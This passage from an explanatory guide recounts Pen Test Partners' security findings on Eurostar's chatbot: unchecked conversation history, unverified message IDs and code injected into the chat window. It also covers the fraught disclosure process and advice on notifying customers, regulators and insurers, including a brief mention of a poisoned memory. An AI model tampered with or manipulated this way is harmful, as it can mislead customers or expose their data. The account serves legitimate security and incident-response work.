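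Apart from the unchecked history, the chatbot did not properly verify conversation and message IDs. It also let a user insert code that ran in the chat window. The code affected only the user's own window at first, but the problem could have become more serious if Eurostar had replayed or shared chats. Pen Test Partners did not try to read other people's conversations. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk.

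After nearly a month, the researchers privately contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn and were told to use the reporting process they had already used. Eurostar had changed or outsourced that process in the meantime and had no record of their report. When they persisted, a security executive made the remark about blackmail. Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners rejected it in a blog post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025).

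Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email. It told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues found in early testing, which is hard to reconcile with weeks of silence. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that the company had fixed the flaws by December, but Donald wrote that his firm still did not know whether Eurostar had fixed all of them.

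The blogger mldangelo, who works on the testing tool Promptfoo, argues that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities, because Pen Test Partners had not shown that anyone could steal data or affect another user. mldangelo considers only one of them a web bug, and a minor one. This is a reasonable objection to calling the flaws critical, but Eurostar had overlooked the email about them and so could not have used it to judge their severity.

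A company can prevent much of this by sending an automatic receipt with a reference number and making one employee responsible for each report. When it changes suppliers, it should forward mail from the old address and transfer the open cases. It can send an occasional test report to check whether anyone reads incoming reports. After fixing a problem, the company should tell the person who reported it what changed and invite them to test it again.

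### Telling customers, regulators and insurers

The company should first notify customers who can still lose money. If an assistant has given out a fraudster's phone number or a false return deadline, the company can use its retrieval logs to find everyone whose conversation included the false passage. The message should give the correct information and explain what to do if the customer has already acted on the wrong answer. No general law requires a company to disclose output that is merely embarrassing, such as a rude poem.

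The rules are stricter when an incident involves personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version applies. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised changes to personal data, which could cover a poisoned memory even if no data was stolen.

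Every US state has its own breach law, and the deadlines and types of data covered vary. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, companies listed in the United States must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Banks, health providers and operators of essential services may have shorter deadlines. A company should list the rules that apply to it in advance, and require its chatbot supplier to report incidents quickly enough to meet them.

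Insurers usually require prompt notice, and some policies cover only claims that the company reports before the policy ends. The company should notify its insurer as soon as a claim looks possible, even if it has not found the cause. It should also check with the insurer before hiring investigators or offering compensation.
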